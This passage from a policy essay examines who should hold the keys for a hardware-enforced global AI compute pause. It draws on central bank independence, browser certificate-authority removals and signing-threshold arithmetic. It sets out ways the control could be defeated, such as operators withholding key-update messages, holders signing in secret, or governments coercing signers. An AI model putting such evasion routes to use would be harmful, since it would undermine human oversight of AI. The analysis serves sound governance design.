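The protections also differ in how easily politicians can change them. Changing the ECB's ban on instructions or its rule on dismissal takes a treaty amendment, which every member state must ratify. Congress could abolish the Federal Reserve's protection with an ordinary law, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) points out. A key holder's protections therefore belong in its founding treaty.

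### Does legal independence change anything?

In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti scored the legal independence of central banks in up to 72 countries from 1950 to 1989. They rated 16 features of each bank's law from 0 to 1, covering the governor's appointment and dismissal, control over policy, the bank's objectives, and limits on lending to the government. Higher scores went with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones.

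The best-known comparison is Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers's *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), which covers 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. It averages two earlier indices of independence into a scale on which the most independent banks score 4. Germany and Switzerland scored 4 and had average inflation of 3.0% and 3.2%. New Zealand scored 1 and averaged 7.6%, and Spain scored 1.5 and averaged 8.5%. Independence showed no clear relation to growth or unemployment, so lower inflation did not seem to require slower growth or higher unemployment. But 16 countries is a small sample, and comparing averages cannot establish that independence caused the lower inflation.

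Later researchers have had much more data. Davide Romelli's index scores 42 features of central bank law, and its 2024 update covers 155 countries and 370 reforms between 1923 and 2023, so researchers can compare a country before and after a reform. Ana Carolina Garriga and Cesar Rodriguez (2020) used another large dataset to study 118 developing countries from 1980 to 2013, and found that legal independence did go with lower inflation, especially in more democratic countries. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan (2010) pooled 59 studies of independence and inflation. They found that journals had favoured positive results, but an effect remained after they corrected for this.

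Adam Posen made the strongest objection in *Declarations Are Not Enough* (1995). He argued that central bank independence and low inflation are both caused by a financial industry that dislikes inflation and has political influence. On this view, the German central bank's statute mattered less than the Germans who would have defended the bank without it. Britain's experience in 1997 is some evidence against this. When the new government unexpectedly let the Bank of England set interest rates, the long-run inflation rate implied by bond prices fell by about half a percentage point within weeks. British attitudes to inflation can hardly have changed that fast, so the law itself probably had an effect.

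Posen's objection is still a serious problem for a key holder. Banks, savers and pensioners notice when they lose money to inflation. The people who would benefit from a compute pause might never know it had protected them, while the companies that lost money would be among the richest in the world. Financial markets would make this worse. A political attack on a central bank tends to weaken the currency and raise the government's borrowing costs, which gives politicians a reason to stop, whereas an attack on a key holder during a pause would probably raise AI share prices.

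### Turnover and the Turkish case

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti found that in developing countries, how often central bank governors changed was a better measure of independence than the statutes were. Iceland averaged 0.03 changes a year, or one every 33 years, while Argentina averaged 0.93, or one about every 13 months. Argentine law gave governors a four-year term, but by custom they offered to resign whenever the government changed, and sometimes when only the finance minister did. Where courts are weak or officials expect to leave when asked, turnover measures the early departures that the law was supposed to prevent.

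Turnover is also an imperfect measure. An obedient governor can keep the job for decades, and high inflation can be a cause of turnover as well as a result. Turnover is still a useful test for candidate key holders because applying it requires no legal expertise. The American AI centre, which has had three names in three years, would fail it.

Turkey shows how a central bank can lose its independence while much of its statute stays in place. When the country moved to a presidential system in July 2018, decrees removed the governor's five-year term from the central bank law and let the president appoint and dismiss governors. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who believes that high interest rates cause inflation, dismissed Governor Murat Çetinkaya in July 2019 after Çetinkaya refused to cut rates. He dismissed the next governor, Murat Uysal, in November 2020, and Uysal's successor, Naci Ağbal,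 in March 2021, two days after Ağbal raised the main rate from 17% to 19%. The lira fell by as much as 15% on the next trading day.

In October 2021, Erdoğan also dismissed three members of the committee that sets interest rates. Under Ağbal's successor, the bank cut the rate to 14% by the end of the year, although inflation was rising. Annual inflation had been about 16% when Ağbal left, and it passed 85% in October 2022. Euro-area inflation peaked at 10.6% that month, so energy prices and the war in Ukraine explain only part of Turkey's rise.

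From 2019 to 2023 Turkey's central bank changed governors four times, or 0.8 times a year, close to Argentina's old rate, even though Turkish law still named price stability as the bank's main objective. The other rules evidently depend on the rule on dismissal, since a narrow objective does little to protect an official whom the president can replace overnight. The dismissal rule also has to protect every voting member, because a president who cannot remove the governor can dismiss the committee instead.

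### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

The Federal Reserve's protections are facing a harder test. On August 20, 2025, a US housing official publicly accused Lisa Cook, one of the governors, of committing mortgage fraud in 2021, before she joined the Board. She denies it. President Trump demanded her resignation, and on August 25 he announced that he had fired her for cause. No president had tried to dismiss a governor in the Federal Reserve's 111 years. Cook says the real reason was that she refused to give in to pressure over interest rates. According to the Federal Reserve's public guide to the Board, governors cannot lose office over their policy views, but a president who wants a different vote can look for other grounds to remove one.

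Cook sued, and on September 9 a federal judge ordered that she stay in office while the case continued. The government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order. In *Trump v. Cook*, issued on June 29, 2026, five of the nine justices refused. They held that courts can review a president's reasons, and that "cause" sets a substantial threshold, which depends on how serious the misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. They did not decide whether the allegations against Cook met that threshold, but ruled against the president on the narrower ground that he had not given her notice of the evidence and a chance to respond.

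In a footnote, the justices allowed the president to try again if he followed that procedure. In October he set up a committee to investigate Fed governor Lisa Cook, according to CBS News' *Trump creates committee to probe allegations of mortgage fraud*. Its three members are his chief economic adviser, his choice for labour secretary, and an official he appointed to head another agency. On November 6 both sides asked the judge to put the lawsuit on hold, Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026) reports. The administration has set a hearing for December 14, according to Talking Points Memo's *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won’t Attend ‘Unfair Hearing’ in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance* (2026), but Cook has refused to attend. Her lawyer called the committee a façade for a decision already made, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in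 White House hearing* (2026), while officials have threatened to go ahead without her and hold her absence against her. She remains a governor.

The law has kept Cook in office for more than 15 months, longer than the shortest pause Buterin proposes. The judge's interim order was crucial, since Bustani won in court after his removal but did not get his job back. A key holder's treaty should therefore let accused members keep their votes until the court rules. It should also have the judges chosen by lot, so that the accuser cannot pick them. Thorough vetting before appointment would help too, because old allegations would come out before a pause rather than during one.

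The Supreme Court's other ruling that day, *Trump v. Slaughter*, matters even more for the choice of institution. *Supreme Court says Fed's Cook can keep her job for now* (Sherman, 2026) reports that it struck down similar protection at the Federal Trade Commission and dramatically expanded presidential power. The Congressional Research Service describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far to a general rule that presidents can dismiss senior executive officials at will. The majority based the exception on the history of American central banking since 1791. A new US agency with an authorization key would have no such history, so a president could probably dismiss its head on the first day of a pause. Congress could not easily prevent this by law, which is a strong reason not to give a key to any agency in the US executive branch.

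### Why governments tie their own hands

The usual argument for an independent central bank is that a government's best plan today may not be its best choice tomorrow. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott called this time inconsistency in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), and Robert Barro and David Gordon applied it to inflation in 1983. In a simple version of Barro and Gordon's model, the government loses ap²/2 from inflation p. Inflation above the expected rate e brings a gain of b(p − e), because surprised firms hire more workers. Both a and b are positive.

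Once people have formed their expectations, the government does best by setting inflation at p = b/a. But people can work this out, so they expect b/a from the start. The government gains nothing because nobody is surprised, and it still loses b²/(2a) from the inflation. It would do better by promising zero inflation, if people believed the promise. Giving the decision to officials who don't share the government's temptation makes the promise believable.

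A government's threat to pause AI has a similar credibility problem. If developers believe that crossing a danger threshold will idle their chips for a year, they have good reason to spend money to stay below it. But if a developer crosses it anyway, the threat has failed, and carrying it out is expensive. The government would be tempted to let the chips run for another week while it looked for a cheaper answer. Developers can foresee this and skip the precautions. A key holder that the government cannot overrule makes the threat credible, and so might rarely have to carry it out.

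Kenneth Rogoff (1985) added that a government should choose a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, but who still cares about jobs. Similarly, a key holder's members should probably worry about catastrophe more than the average politician does, but they should care about other things too, because otherwise they would never sign an authorization.

### Paul Tucker's tests

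A good reason to delegate a power does not make it legitimate for unelected officials to hold it. Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, proposes tests for this in *Unelected Power* (2018). Elected politicians should hand a power to an independent agency only if:

- they can state its goal clearly enough to monitor;
- the public's preferences about that goal are settled;
- politicians could not credibly commit to the policy themselves;
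- the agency's tools are likely to work, and experts outside it can criticise how it uses them;
- it will not make major choices about values, or about who gains and who loses;
- a legislature is able to oversee it;
- society can reward its officials with prestige, so that they care about their reputations.

A key holder clearly meets the test's commitment criterion. It could meet the first criterion, a clear goal, if the treaty listed specific conditions, such as an AI system copying itself beyond its developer's control. "Prevent catastrophe" would be far too vague. Public preferences are only partly settled, because nearly everybody wants to avoid a catastrophe but people disagree about how much to give up to avoid a small chance of one. The tools the holder would need do not exist yet, and many of the experts who could criticise their use work for the companies a pause would hurt. There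 is also no world legislature to oversee the holder.

The test on gains and losses is the hardest to pass. A cut of 90% or more in the world's compute would hurt some countries far more than others and could shift the military balance between them. Central banks also help some people and hurt others when they raise interest rates, but much less drastically. Governments should therefore decide whether to accept these effects when they negotiate the treaty, and leave the key holder to judge only whether a condition listed in the treaty has been met.

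No list of grounds for stopping signing will cover every danger. Tucker thinks the law should settle in advance what happens in an emergency, so that unelected officials do not have to invent powers for themselves. A treaty could let the holder stop signing for up to four weeks on grounds outside the list. The pause would then end unless a fixed majority of member governments voted to continue it. This would allow some mistaken pauses, but the time limit would keep them short.

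### Judging a holder that never refuses

The central bank template fits least well on accountability. Statistics offices measure inflation every month, so a member of the ECB's Executive Board can be judged on 96 readings over an eight-year term. A member of the key holder who served nine years would take part in about 470 weekly decisions. If the conditions for a pause never arose, all of them would be decisions to sign, and a member who would have resisted political pressure would have the same record as one who would have given in. A pause would provide little evidence either, because if no disaster followed, critics could say there had never been any danger, and nobody could prove them wrong.

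The holder would have to create other evidence. Its members could publish probability forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do in the next few months, which anyone could score afterwards. A member who made 20 forecasts a quarter would have 240 results after three years. Good forecasts would be evidence of a member's judgment, though not of their courage. Outside examiners could also run an exercise in which the board votes on realistic but invented evidence, with no effect on any chip, and publish how members voted.

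The holder could release its signature a day late once a year, on an announced date, so that every chip stopped for 24 hours. This would reduce the year's compute by about 0.3%, and hospitals and other essential users would need time to prepare. It would test the circuits, give operators practice in shutting down, and get governments used to seeing the chips stop. However, a single planned day would be weak evidence of how a board would behave forty weeks into a real pause.

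## How a key holder could be removed

A key holder that governments cannot dismiss may still lose its key, hide a theft or start taking secret orders, so a compute scheme also needs a way to replace it. The best precedent is the web, where browser makers have been removing untrustworthy signers for 15 years.

### How browsers decide whom to trust

When a browser opens a secure website, the site presents a certificate for its public key. A certificate authority (CA) signs the certificate after checking that the key belongs to the site. The CA keeps a root key offline and uses it to certify intermediate keys, which sign the websites' certificates. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of the root certificates they accept. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, each maintain a list under a root programme, a set of rules for admitting and removing authorities.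 MK's *How eMudhra became part of the internet's trust system* puts the number of organizations that every major browser trusts at roughly a hundred.

Any web certificate authority can sign a certificate for almost any site, so one bad authority endangers everyone. But sites can get certificates from other authorities, so removing a bad one causes limited disruption. Since 2018, Chrome has required new certificates to appear in searchable public logs. A log returns a signed timestamp for each certificate, and its operator cannot quietly delete an entry.

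### From report to removal

The browser makers share a set of reporting rules, CCADB's *Incident Reporting Guidelines* (2023), which they last revised in March 2026. Under these rules and the browser makers' own policies, a removal usually goes like this:

1. The authority publishes an incident report. It has 72 hours after learning of a problem to disclose it, and 14 more days to explain the causes in full. Anyone else with good evidence can file a report too.
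2. Browser staff, competitors and members of the public ask questions on Mozilla's open bug tracker. The authority must reply within seven days, if only to say when it will answer properly.
3. Each root programme makes its own decision. Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires an authority to be worth more to Chrome's users than the risk it poses, and leaves the choice of action to Google's "sole discretion".
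4. The browser maker announces a cut-off date. Certificates from before that date work until they expire, and later ones bring up a full-page warning. Chrome goes by the earliest log timestamp, so the authority gains nothing by writing a false date on a certificate. If an attacker may have a key, the browser maker blocks it at once.
5. Customers move to other authorities. Once no valid certificates remain, the browser maker deletes the root.

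### DigiNotar to eMudhra

In July 2011 an intruder used the systems of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, to issue at least 531 false certificates. DigiNotar noticed on July 19 and revoked the ones it knew about, but told neither the browser makers nor the public. On August 28 a user in Iran reported a warning from Chrome, which had a built-in list of the keys that Google's sites used. Somebody had been intercepting Iranians' connections to Google, and investigators later counted about 300,000 affected internet addresses. Browser makers began blocking DigiNotar the next day.

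The Dutch government relied on DigiNotar for its websites. At the government's request, Mozilla at first exempted government certificates, but it withdrew the exemption within days. Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands so that public services could switch. DigiNotar went bankrupt in September.

WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority, bought its Israeli competitor StartCom in 2015 without telling the browser makers. It also backdated certificates to get around a deadline for retiring a weak algorithm. Both companies denied the accusations until Mozilla had collected enough evidence to prove them. Mozilla and Google then rejected any certificate issued after October 21, 2016. StartCom had issued many of its certificates for free, so a lot of small sites had to switch to another authority. StartCom closed about a year later.

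Symantec was much larger, with more than 30% of the web's valid certificates in 2015, according to Google. That year Google found in the public logs that Symantec staff had issued test certificates for google.com without permission. Symantec first reported 23 unauthorized test certificates, but the total for all domains later passed 2,600. In January 2017 an independent researcher found more improper certificates in the logs, and Google concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise partners that had issued at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec said only 127 of them were improper. It sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million and a stake in the company. Chrome rejected the last of the old Symantec certificates in October 2018, but Mozilla postponed the same step because more than 1% of the top million websites still used them.

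Entrust's errors were more routine. In 2024 it issued about 26,000 certificates without a required link, then was slow to revoke them because doing so would have inconvenienced customers. *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) traces the company's persistent problems back to 2020. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Entrust's chief executive wrote in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (Wilkinson, 2024) that the company was disappointed by Google's decision to stop trusting its new certificates, but understood what had led to it. He also told customers that the events had "no security implications", according to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*. The disruption was mild because existing certificates kept working, and Entrust sold its certificate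 business early in 2025.

Google next removed Chunghwa Telecom in Taiwan and Netlock in Hungary. Its *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) gives much the same reasons as for Entrust, this time based on about a year of conduct. Existing certificates again stayed valid, and companies could override the change on their own machines.

The latest case is more alarming. On October 17, 2026, a researcher called Wayne used each of eight intermediate keys from eMudhra, an Indian authority, to sign the message "We have a problem here", which proved to browser makers that the keys were compromised. A private key of this type should be a random number more than 100 digits long. According to Generator Labs' *The eMudhra CA Keys Anyone Could Calculate* (2026), eMudhra's had at most three digits, and one was the number 4. Markovic (2026) reports in *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing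 keys exposed to anyone* that anyone could find them in less than a second by trying every possibility.

Mozilla received the report at 20:06 and had blocked the keys in Firefox by 22:59, according to Jackson's *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Chrome blocked them the same day, Apple two days later and Microsoft the day after that, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026). Much other software does not fetch lists of blocked keys, so it could block these only after an update.

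eMudhra said that it had revoked the affected authorities within 14 hours and that no website's certificate had come from them, according to IANS's *eMudhra to exit global SSL/TLS certificate business after security incident* (2026). On October 22 it left the business, which brought in about 1% of its revenue. By its own first estimate, customers had about 30,000 certificates to replace, as EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026) reports. That did not end the matter. In Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store*, Google complained that eMudhra had not properly answered questions about how it handled its keys, and set a cut-off of November 16 for its remaining root.

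| Authority | From first alarm to rejection of new certificates | Older certificates |
|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | 1 day | Blocked within days |
| WoSign and StartCom | 8 weeks | Phased out over the next 11 months |
| Symantec | 10 months, counting from January 2017 | Phased out by October 2018 in Chrome |
| Entrust | 6 months, counting from Mozilla's public summary in May 2024 | Valid until they expired |
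| Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock | 9 weeks, counting from Google's announcement | Valid until they expired |
| eMudhra | Same day for the weak keys, 30 days for the remaining root | Valid until they expire, except under the weak keys and the root above them |

### What got authorities removed

Concealing problems did certificate authorities more damage than making mistakes. In 2020 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, found a bug that affected about three million certificates. It disclosed the bug immediately and remained trusted, even though it left more than a million of the certificates unrevoked. Two years later Mozilla and Microsoft dropped the authority TrustCor over its ties to a company whose software secretly collected phone users' data, although nobody had found a bad certificate. Unmitigated Risk's *Déjà Vu in the WebPKI* argues that root programmes rarely remove an authority over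 one incident, and usually do so after it has misidentified causes, repeated mistakes and failed to deliver promised fixes. It also lists "not relevant to security" among the excuses that root programmes reject, which is close to what Entrust told its customers. The eMudhra keys were bad enough to block regardless of how it responded, but it lost the other root because it stayed silent afterwards.

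Public logs made much of this visible. Without them, Google might never have learned about Symantec's test certificates. But logs help only if people read them. Unmitigated Risk (2025) reports that in September 2025 somebody noticed that Fina, a Croatian authority, had issued certificates for 1.1.1.1, an address that the internet company Cloudflare uses for encrypted DNS. Fina had been issuing them since February 2024. Cloudflare should have been watching the logs but had missed the entries.

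Symantec got the longest notice partly because millions of sites depended on it, and partly because its problem was one of supervision, whereas DigiNotar's attacker was still at large. A compute key holder would be in a far stronger position than Symantec because every covered chip would need its signature, so people would find reasons to give it another chance.

### A few companies as judges

Certificate authorities cannot appeal a root programme's decision. Chrome has roughly two-thirds of the browser market, so removal from its list alone would nearly end an authority's business, and Google runs a large certificate authority of its own. *Information on HARICA Incidents*, by the Czech academic network CESNET, describes the forum that writes the common rules as primarily controlled by Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla. CESNET was explaining to administrators why they had to renew certificates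 at short notice, some of them twice, after its supplier HARICA broke its own policy. Google can also retire a whole class of keys. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chrome’s March 2027 certificate change puts some website operators on a deadline*, reports that from March 2027 Chrome will show warnings on sites that rely on certain authority keys of one common type.

The European Union has tried to limit this power. In 2021 the Commission proposed requiring browsers to recognize "qualified" website certificates, which come from authorities that national supervisors approve. It wanted to give people verified information about who runs a site. More than 500 researchers signed an open letter against the plan in 2023. They feared that any member state could place an authority in everybody's browser and use it to intercept traffic, and that browser makers could not remove it without that state's permission.

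The final law, in force since May 2024, keeps the duty in Article 45 but adds an exception. A browser maker with substantiated concerns about a security breach or a certificate's integrity can take precautionary measures. It must notify the Commission and the national supervisor, which investigates. If the supervisor decides not to withdraw the certificate's status, it asks the browser maker to lift the measures. It is unclear whether a pattern of poor answers, like the one that led Chrome to drop Netlock, would count as a substantiated concern.

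The DigiNotar case is a strong argument against letting governments make the final decision on removal, because the Dutch government was both DigiNotar's customer and the party asking for delay. Governments are right that nobody elected Google to judge Hungarian or Taiwanese companies, but four browser makers decide separately, using evidence that anyone can read, and publish their reasons. For chips, the companies that install the root of trust would make the equivalent decision, and they would have a conflict of interest because they sell the product that a pause would stop.

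### Three signers instead of a hundred

Under a 3-of-3 rule, removing a key holder without replacing it stops every covered chip. A holder that behaved badly could therefore stay in place because nobody was willing to stop the chips to remove it.

Losing a compute key is more urgent than having it stolen, the reverse of the order on the web. A stolen web key is an emergency, but an authority that loses its key only stops issuing certificates. If a compute key holder loses its key, the chips stop within a week. A stolen copy is useful only once the true holder refuses to authorize the chips, so there may be months to arrange a replacement, unless a pause has already begun.

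Refusing to sign is the worst thing a key holder can do in ordinary times, but in a crisis it is the holder's job. Most attempts to remove a holder would therefore come when it was signing too little, whereas browser makers remove certificate authorities for signing too much. Anyone who can replace a holder can end a pause by choosing a successor that will sign.

Public logs would help less than they do on the web. They would reveal an extra signature, or one that covered only some chips, but not whether a holder had refused to sign for a bad reason. Deciding that would require weighing evidence, and the web's procedure of public reports and deadlines for answers would help.

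Planned changes are easier. Before Google accepts an authority's new root key, the authority must certify it with the old one, so that copies of Chrome that no longer receive updates will also accept it. The holder of a compute key could switch to a new key in the same way. The chip should also require the other two signatures for the switch, because otherwise a thief could use a stolen key to authorize their own. Google warns authorities not to assume that trust transfers when their ownership changes, and a holder that governments merge or reorganize should likewise have to qualify again.

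Removing a key holder does not work if data-centre operators can withhold the removal message from their chips, and an operator who preferred the old key would do so. The weekly authorization message should therefore list the current public keys, so that a chip cannot get another week's permission from the remaining holders without also receiving the updated list.

### Ways to install a successor

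Chipmakers could build in spare public keys at manufacture, with other institutions holding the matching private keys. If a chip accepted any spare in place of any missing signature, three spares would turn 3-of-3 into 3-of-6. The chips could then keep running after the loss of one holder, but a pause would need four refusals instead of one. Each spare could instead stand in for only one holder, as a deputy. Both the holder and its deputy would then have to refuse before the chips stopped, so the deputy could overrule the holder's refusal. Either version would give power to the institutions holding the spares and to whoever chose them years earlier. That choice would be hard to correct because the keys would be in permanent memory. If one of the spares turned out to be as weak as eMudhra's, browser makers' three-hour fix would be unavailable.

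Another remedy is to let the two remaining holders replace the third by both signing a message that names a new key, which every chip would then accept. This doesn't require guessing about future institutions, but any two holders could replace the third with an obedient body whenever it alone chose to pause, which in effect changes the rule to 2-of-3.

A compulsory delay would limit that power. If a replacement took effect only after 26 weeks, a lone holder could keep a pause going for half a year. Protecting a pause as long as Buterin wants would require a delay of 52 to 104 weeks, but then the chips would stay off for just as long if a holder lost both its vaults in a war. A chip could not apply different delays to refusal and disappearance, because its owner would never pass on the message proving the holder was alive and refusing. The chip would also need to time the delay itself, since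 two holders could sign a whole year's messages in an afternoon.

Updates signed by the chipmaker would be the closest equivalent of a browser update. They could remove a bad key in hours and install any successor, but they would bring back the override that hardwired checks are meant to eliminate. Nvidia could replace all three public keys on its chips with its own, and the US government could try to make it do so. Each of the five chipmakers would also hold this power separately. If only one of them installed an obedient holder, its customers' chips would work while everyone else's were off.

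Spare keys and a vote of the remaining holders are safer together than separately. The chips could carry a few dormant spare keys and activate one only with signatures from both remaining holders and from a court named in the treaty. The court would never sign the weekly messages, so losing its key would not stop any chips. Two holders could not remove the third without the court, and they could not replace it with a new holder they had created, because the replacement key would have to be one of the spares already in the chip. The chipmaker would have no say after manufacture.

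The court gains most of the added power. It could end a pause if both other holders agreed, or keep the chips stopped by refusing to replace a holder that had disappeared. Its grounds for removal should resemble those that mattered on the web, such as hiding a theft, giving false answers in an investigation, or losing the ability to sign. The court should not remove a holder for refusing to sign under the treaty's conditions, however expensive the refusal is.

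## Choosing a set of signers

Three excellent key holders can still make a poor set if they all depend on the same government, because one threat may be enough to make them all sign. Three weaker institutions with different patrons could be harder to coerce, because someone would have to threaten each one separately. The signing rule also matters, since it can make the same three holders prone to accidental stoppages or unlikely to sustain a pause.

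### The arithmetic of the signing rule

The earlier estimate for 3-of-3 assumed that each holder accidentally misses a given week with probability p, independently of the others. The chips' permission then lapses with probability 1 − (1 − p)³ a week. Under 2-of-3, it lapses only if at least two holders miss the same week. Either one of the three possible pairs misses it or all three holders do, so the probability is 3p²(1 − p) + p³.

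With p at 0.1%, the weekly chance of a lapse is about 0.3% under 3-of-3 and 0.0003% under 2-of-3. Over 52 weeks, the chance of an accidental stoppage is 14% under 3-of-3, or roughly one every six years, and about 0.02% under 2-of-3, or roughly one every 6,400 years.

The same formulas apply to deliberate refusals, but here a high probability is desirable. Suppose the danger is real and each holder has a 30% chance of withholding its signature for the whole pause despite the pressure. The probability that at least one of the three does so is 1 − 0.7³, or 66%, but the probability that at least two do is only 22%. Moving from 3-of-3 to 2-of-3 therefore almost eliminates accidental stoppages but cuts the chance of sustaining a justified pause by two-thirds.

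As with the cards that activate an HSM, any m of the n holders can keep the chips on, and any n − m + 1 can turn them off. These numbers add up to n + 1, so for a fixed n, making it harder to force the chips on also makes it easier to turn them off. A larger set of holders allows a compromise between the two.

| Rule | Signatures that keep the chips on | Refusals that stop them | Accidental stoppage in a year | Justified pause lasts |
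|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 | 14% | 66% |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 0.02% | 22% |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 | 0.05% | 47% |

Buterin's condition on military ties would have to change under a 4-of-5 rule. Two holders would have to refuse to sign before any compute stopped, so at least two should be civilian. Finding five suitable institutions would also be much harder than finding three. It may be easier to keep 3-of-3 and make each holder more reliable, for example by having it release its signatures a week early.

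### What published designs say about several signers

Several designs for chip controls divide the power to authorize compute among multiple parties. Petrie recommends a quorum of independent parties for his embedded off-switches, so that a thief with one key cannot issue unlimited licences. He relies on encrypted backups in several places in case an attacker destroys the keys.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) presents the signature check for flexHEG devices as a short program. The security processor counts the valid signatures on an update, at most one from each party on its list, and accepts the update once there are enough. The threshold can vary with the stakes, so that a change to the whole system needs a supermajority while an adjustment to one setting needs fewer signatures. An update can also change the list of signers, so a coalition large enough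 to pass such an update could permanently exclude the other parties.

A companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), considers how this would work in a treaty. In its basic version, all the "approvers" must sign any new rules, but a majority can extend the current ones. Otherwise, any one approver could make demands by threatening to let the rules expire, which would lock the chips. Buterin's weekly signature is this kind of extension, because it renews permission without changing any rule. A scheme with three holders that followed the paper's example would require two of them to sign each week.

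The choice depends on whether it is worse to restrict compute too little or too much. If every holder must consent to new restrictions, the one most tolerant of risk decides how strict they are. If every holder must consent to continued operation, as under 3-of-3, the most cautious one decides. The companion paper says such a veto could be desirable because the development of advanced AI may affect everybody's survival. It suggests that a veto would be more workable if it covered only the chips used for AI research, so that critical systems could keep running. Buterin's common signature cannot stop those chips without also stopping critical systems.

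A majority rule also makes it easier to cheat in secret. Under 2-of-3, two holders could join a pause in public and then privately sign a message for a friendly government's data centres. Their signatures would work on any chip, but nobody else would have a copy. *Technical Options* notes that it is easy to prove that a party signed something but hard to prove that it did not, which would probably take evidence from every device containing its key. One remedy is to keep each key in a device that numbers everything it signs. Buterin's optional proof of publication on a blockchain would also expose a private signature.

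None of these designs specifies which institutions should sign. Petrie and Al Ramiah and colleagues leave open whether the signers would be national regulators or some international arrangement. In the flexHEG papers, the expected approvers are major states or blocs, and the papers suggest that smaller states could share one vote. Chandra and colleagues write that whoever holds the licence-signing key is the governance authority. They mention a group of stakeholders' representatives, a regulator or an escrow agent as possible holders, without choosing among them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists an institutional structure as one of three components of an international AI agreement, but analyses only the technical mechanisms.

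The omission is understandable. Petrie and colleagues think it extremely difficult to find or create an entity that all the major powers would trust with such authority, so they propose their hardware as a substitute. This works fairly well for verification, where a device can confirm a claim without revealing a company's secrets, but less well for a pause, because the hardware still has to accept somebody's signature.

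### When holders fail together

The calculations so far assume that the holders fail independently. Nuclear engineers have distrusted this assumption since the 1970s because one cause can disable a safety system and its backups together, which they call common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain these failures by a root cause and a coupling factor, which is whatever the failed parts have in common. If a faulty HSM model stopped three key holders from signing, the fault would be the root cause, and the coupling factor would be that all three had bought the same model.

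The usual way to estimate the effect is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It assumes that a fraction β of each part's failures hit every part at once. A key holder would then fail together with the others with probability βp, and alone with probability (1 − β)p. Under 2-of-3, the weekly chance of a lapse is approximately

βp + 3[(1 − β)p]².

With p at 0.1% and β at 10%, the chance of an accidental stoppage in a year is about 0.5%, more than 30 times the figure for independent holders. Nearly all of this risk comes from βp, which is the same under any voting rule, so adding holders or lowering the threshold does not help. The risk falls only if the holders are more reliable or have less in common.

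Under 3-of-3, shared causes slightly lower the yearly chance of an accidental stoppage, from 14.5% to 13.6%, because failures that would have caused separate stoppages now coincide. But they also make a pause less likely to last. Suppose one government has a probability s of being able to make all three holders sign at once, and that otherwise each holder has an independent 30% chance of holding out. The pause then lasts with probability (1 − s) × 66%. If s is 50%, that is 33%, and adding more holders with the same weakness could not raise it above 50%.

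Engineers often estimate β with checklists. One that Humphreys proposed in 1987 gives values from 0.1% to 30%, with the most weight on operating procedures and the next most on keeping the parts separate. Rausand and Lundteigen report the criticism that the scores in a later international checklist seem arbitrary. A number for international institutions would be even harder to defend, so it is more useful to look for what they share. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, looks for components with a similar mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. For key holders, the main things to check are:

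- the host state, since one court order or invasion could reach every holder in the same country;
- the main funder, which could cut several budgets with a single decision;
- the dominant member states, because the same foreign ministries instruct delegates at many organizations, and a coalition that wins a vote in one will probably win it in the others;
- the equipment supplier, since a flaw in one HSM model, or the end of its production, would affect everyone who uses it;
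- the cloud provider, because an intruder could read several holders' deliberations at once, as the intruders with Microsoft's stolen key read the mail of 22 organizations.

### Three sets compared

Three sample sets show how much these dependencies can vary. The first consists of three UN-system bodies, the IAEA, the ITU and ICAO. The second consists of an American, a Chinese and a Singaporean AI institute. The third combines a new treaty agency for AI, ICANN as the technical body, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) as the neutral organization. The entries on equipment and cloud services are guesses, since a holder could change suppliers before it got a key.

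| Dependency | UN-system set | National set | Mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | Austria, Switzerland, Canada | United States, China, Singapore | A state chosen in the treaty, the United States, Switzerland |
| Main funder | Largely the same governments | Three separate governments | An endowment, domain-name fees, banking profits |
| Dominant states | Largely the same in all three | One in each institute | The United States has influence over all three, by different routes |
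| Equipment supplier | Probably overlaps | Probably separate for the United States and China | Probably overlaps |
| Cloud provider | Probably overlaps | Probably separate for the United States and China | Probably overlaps |

The UN-system set has vaults in three countries, legal immunity and almost worldwide membership. But a group of governments that wanted the chips turned back on could send the same instructions to its delegates in Vienna, Geneva and Montreal, and a large contributor could withhold its dues from all three bodies. Because the three are politically almost a single body, the set would cope well with a fire or a stolen key but badly with a determined coalition of members.

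The signers in the national set have the least in common, and this set comes closest to treating the United States and China as equals, which matters to Buterin. In *d/acc* he criticises a proposal by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that the United States should race to a decisive lead and then essentially force China to accept limits. A Chinese key holder could be technically capable. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) credits China with the world's most extensive and detailed AI regulations, including mandatory registration and testing of models.

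However, each national institute answers to its own government. If all three signatures were required, the US or China could halt the world's AI chips over a trade dispute. If two were enough, Singapore would have the deciding vote whenever the US and China disagreed, and both would put pressure on it. If the US and China agreed to keep racing, Singapore's refusal would have no effect.

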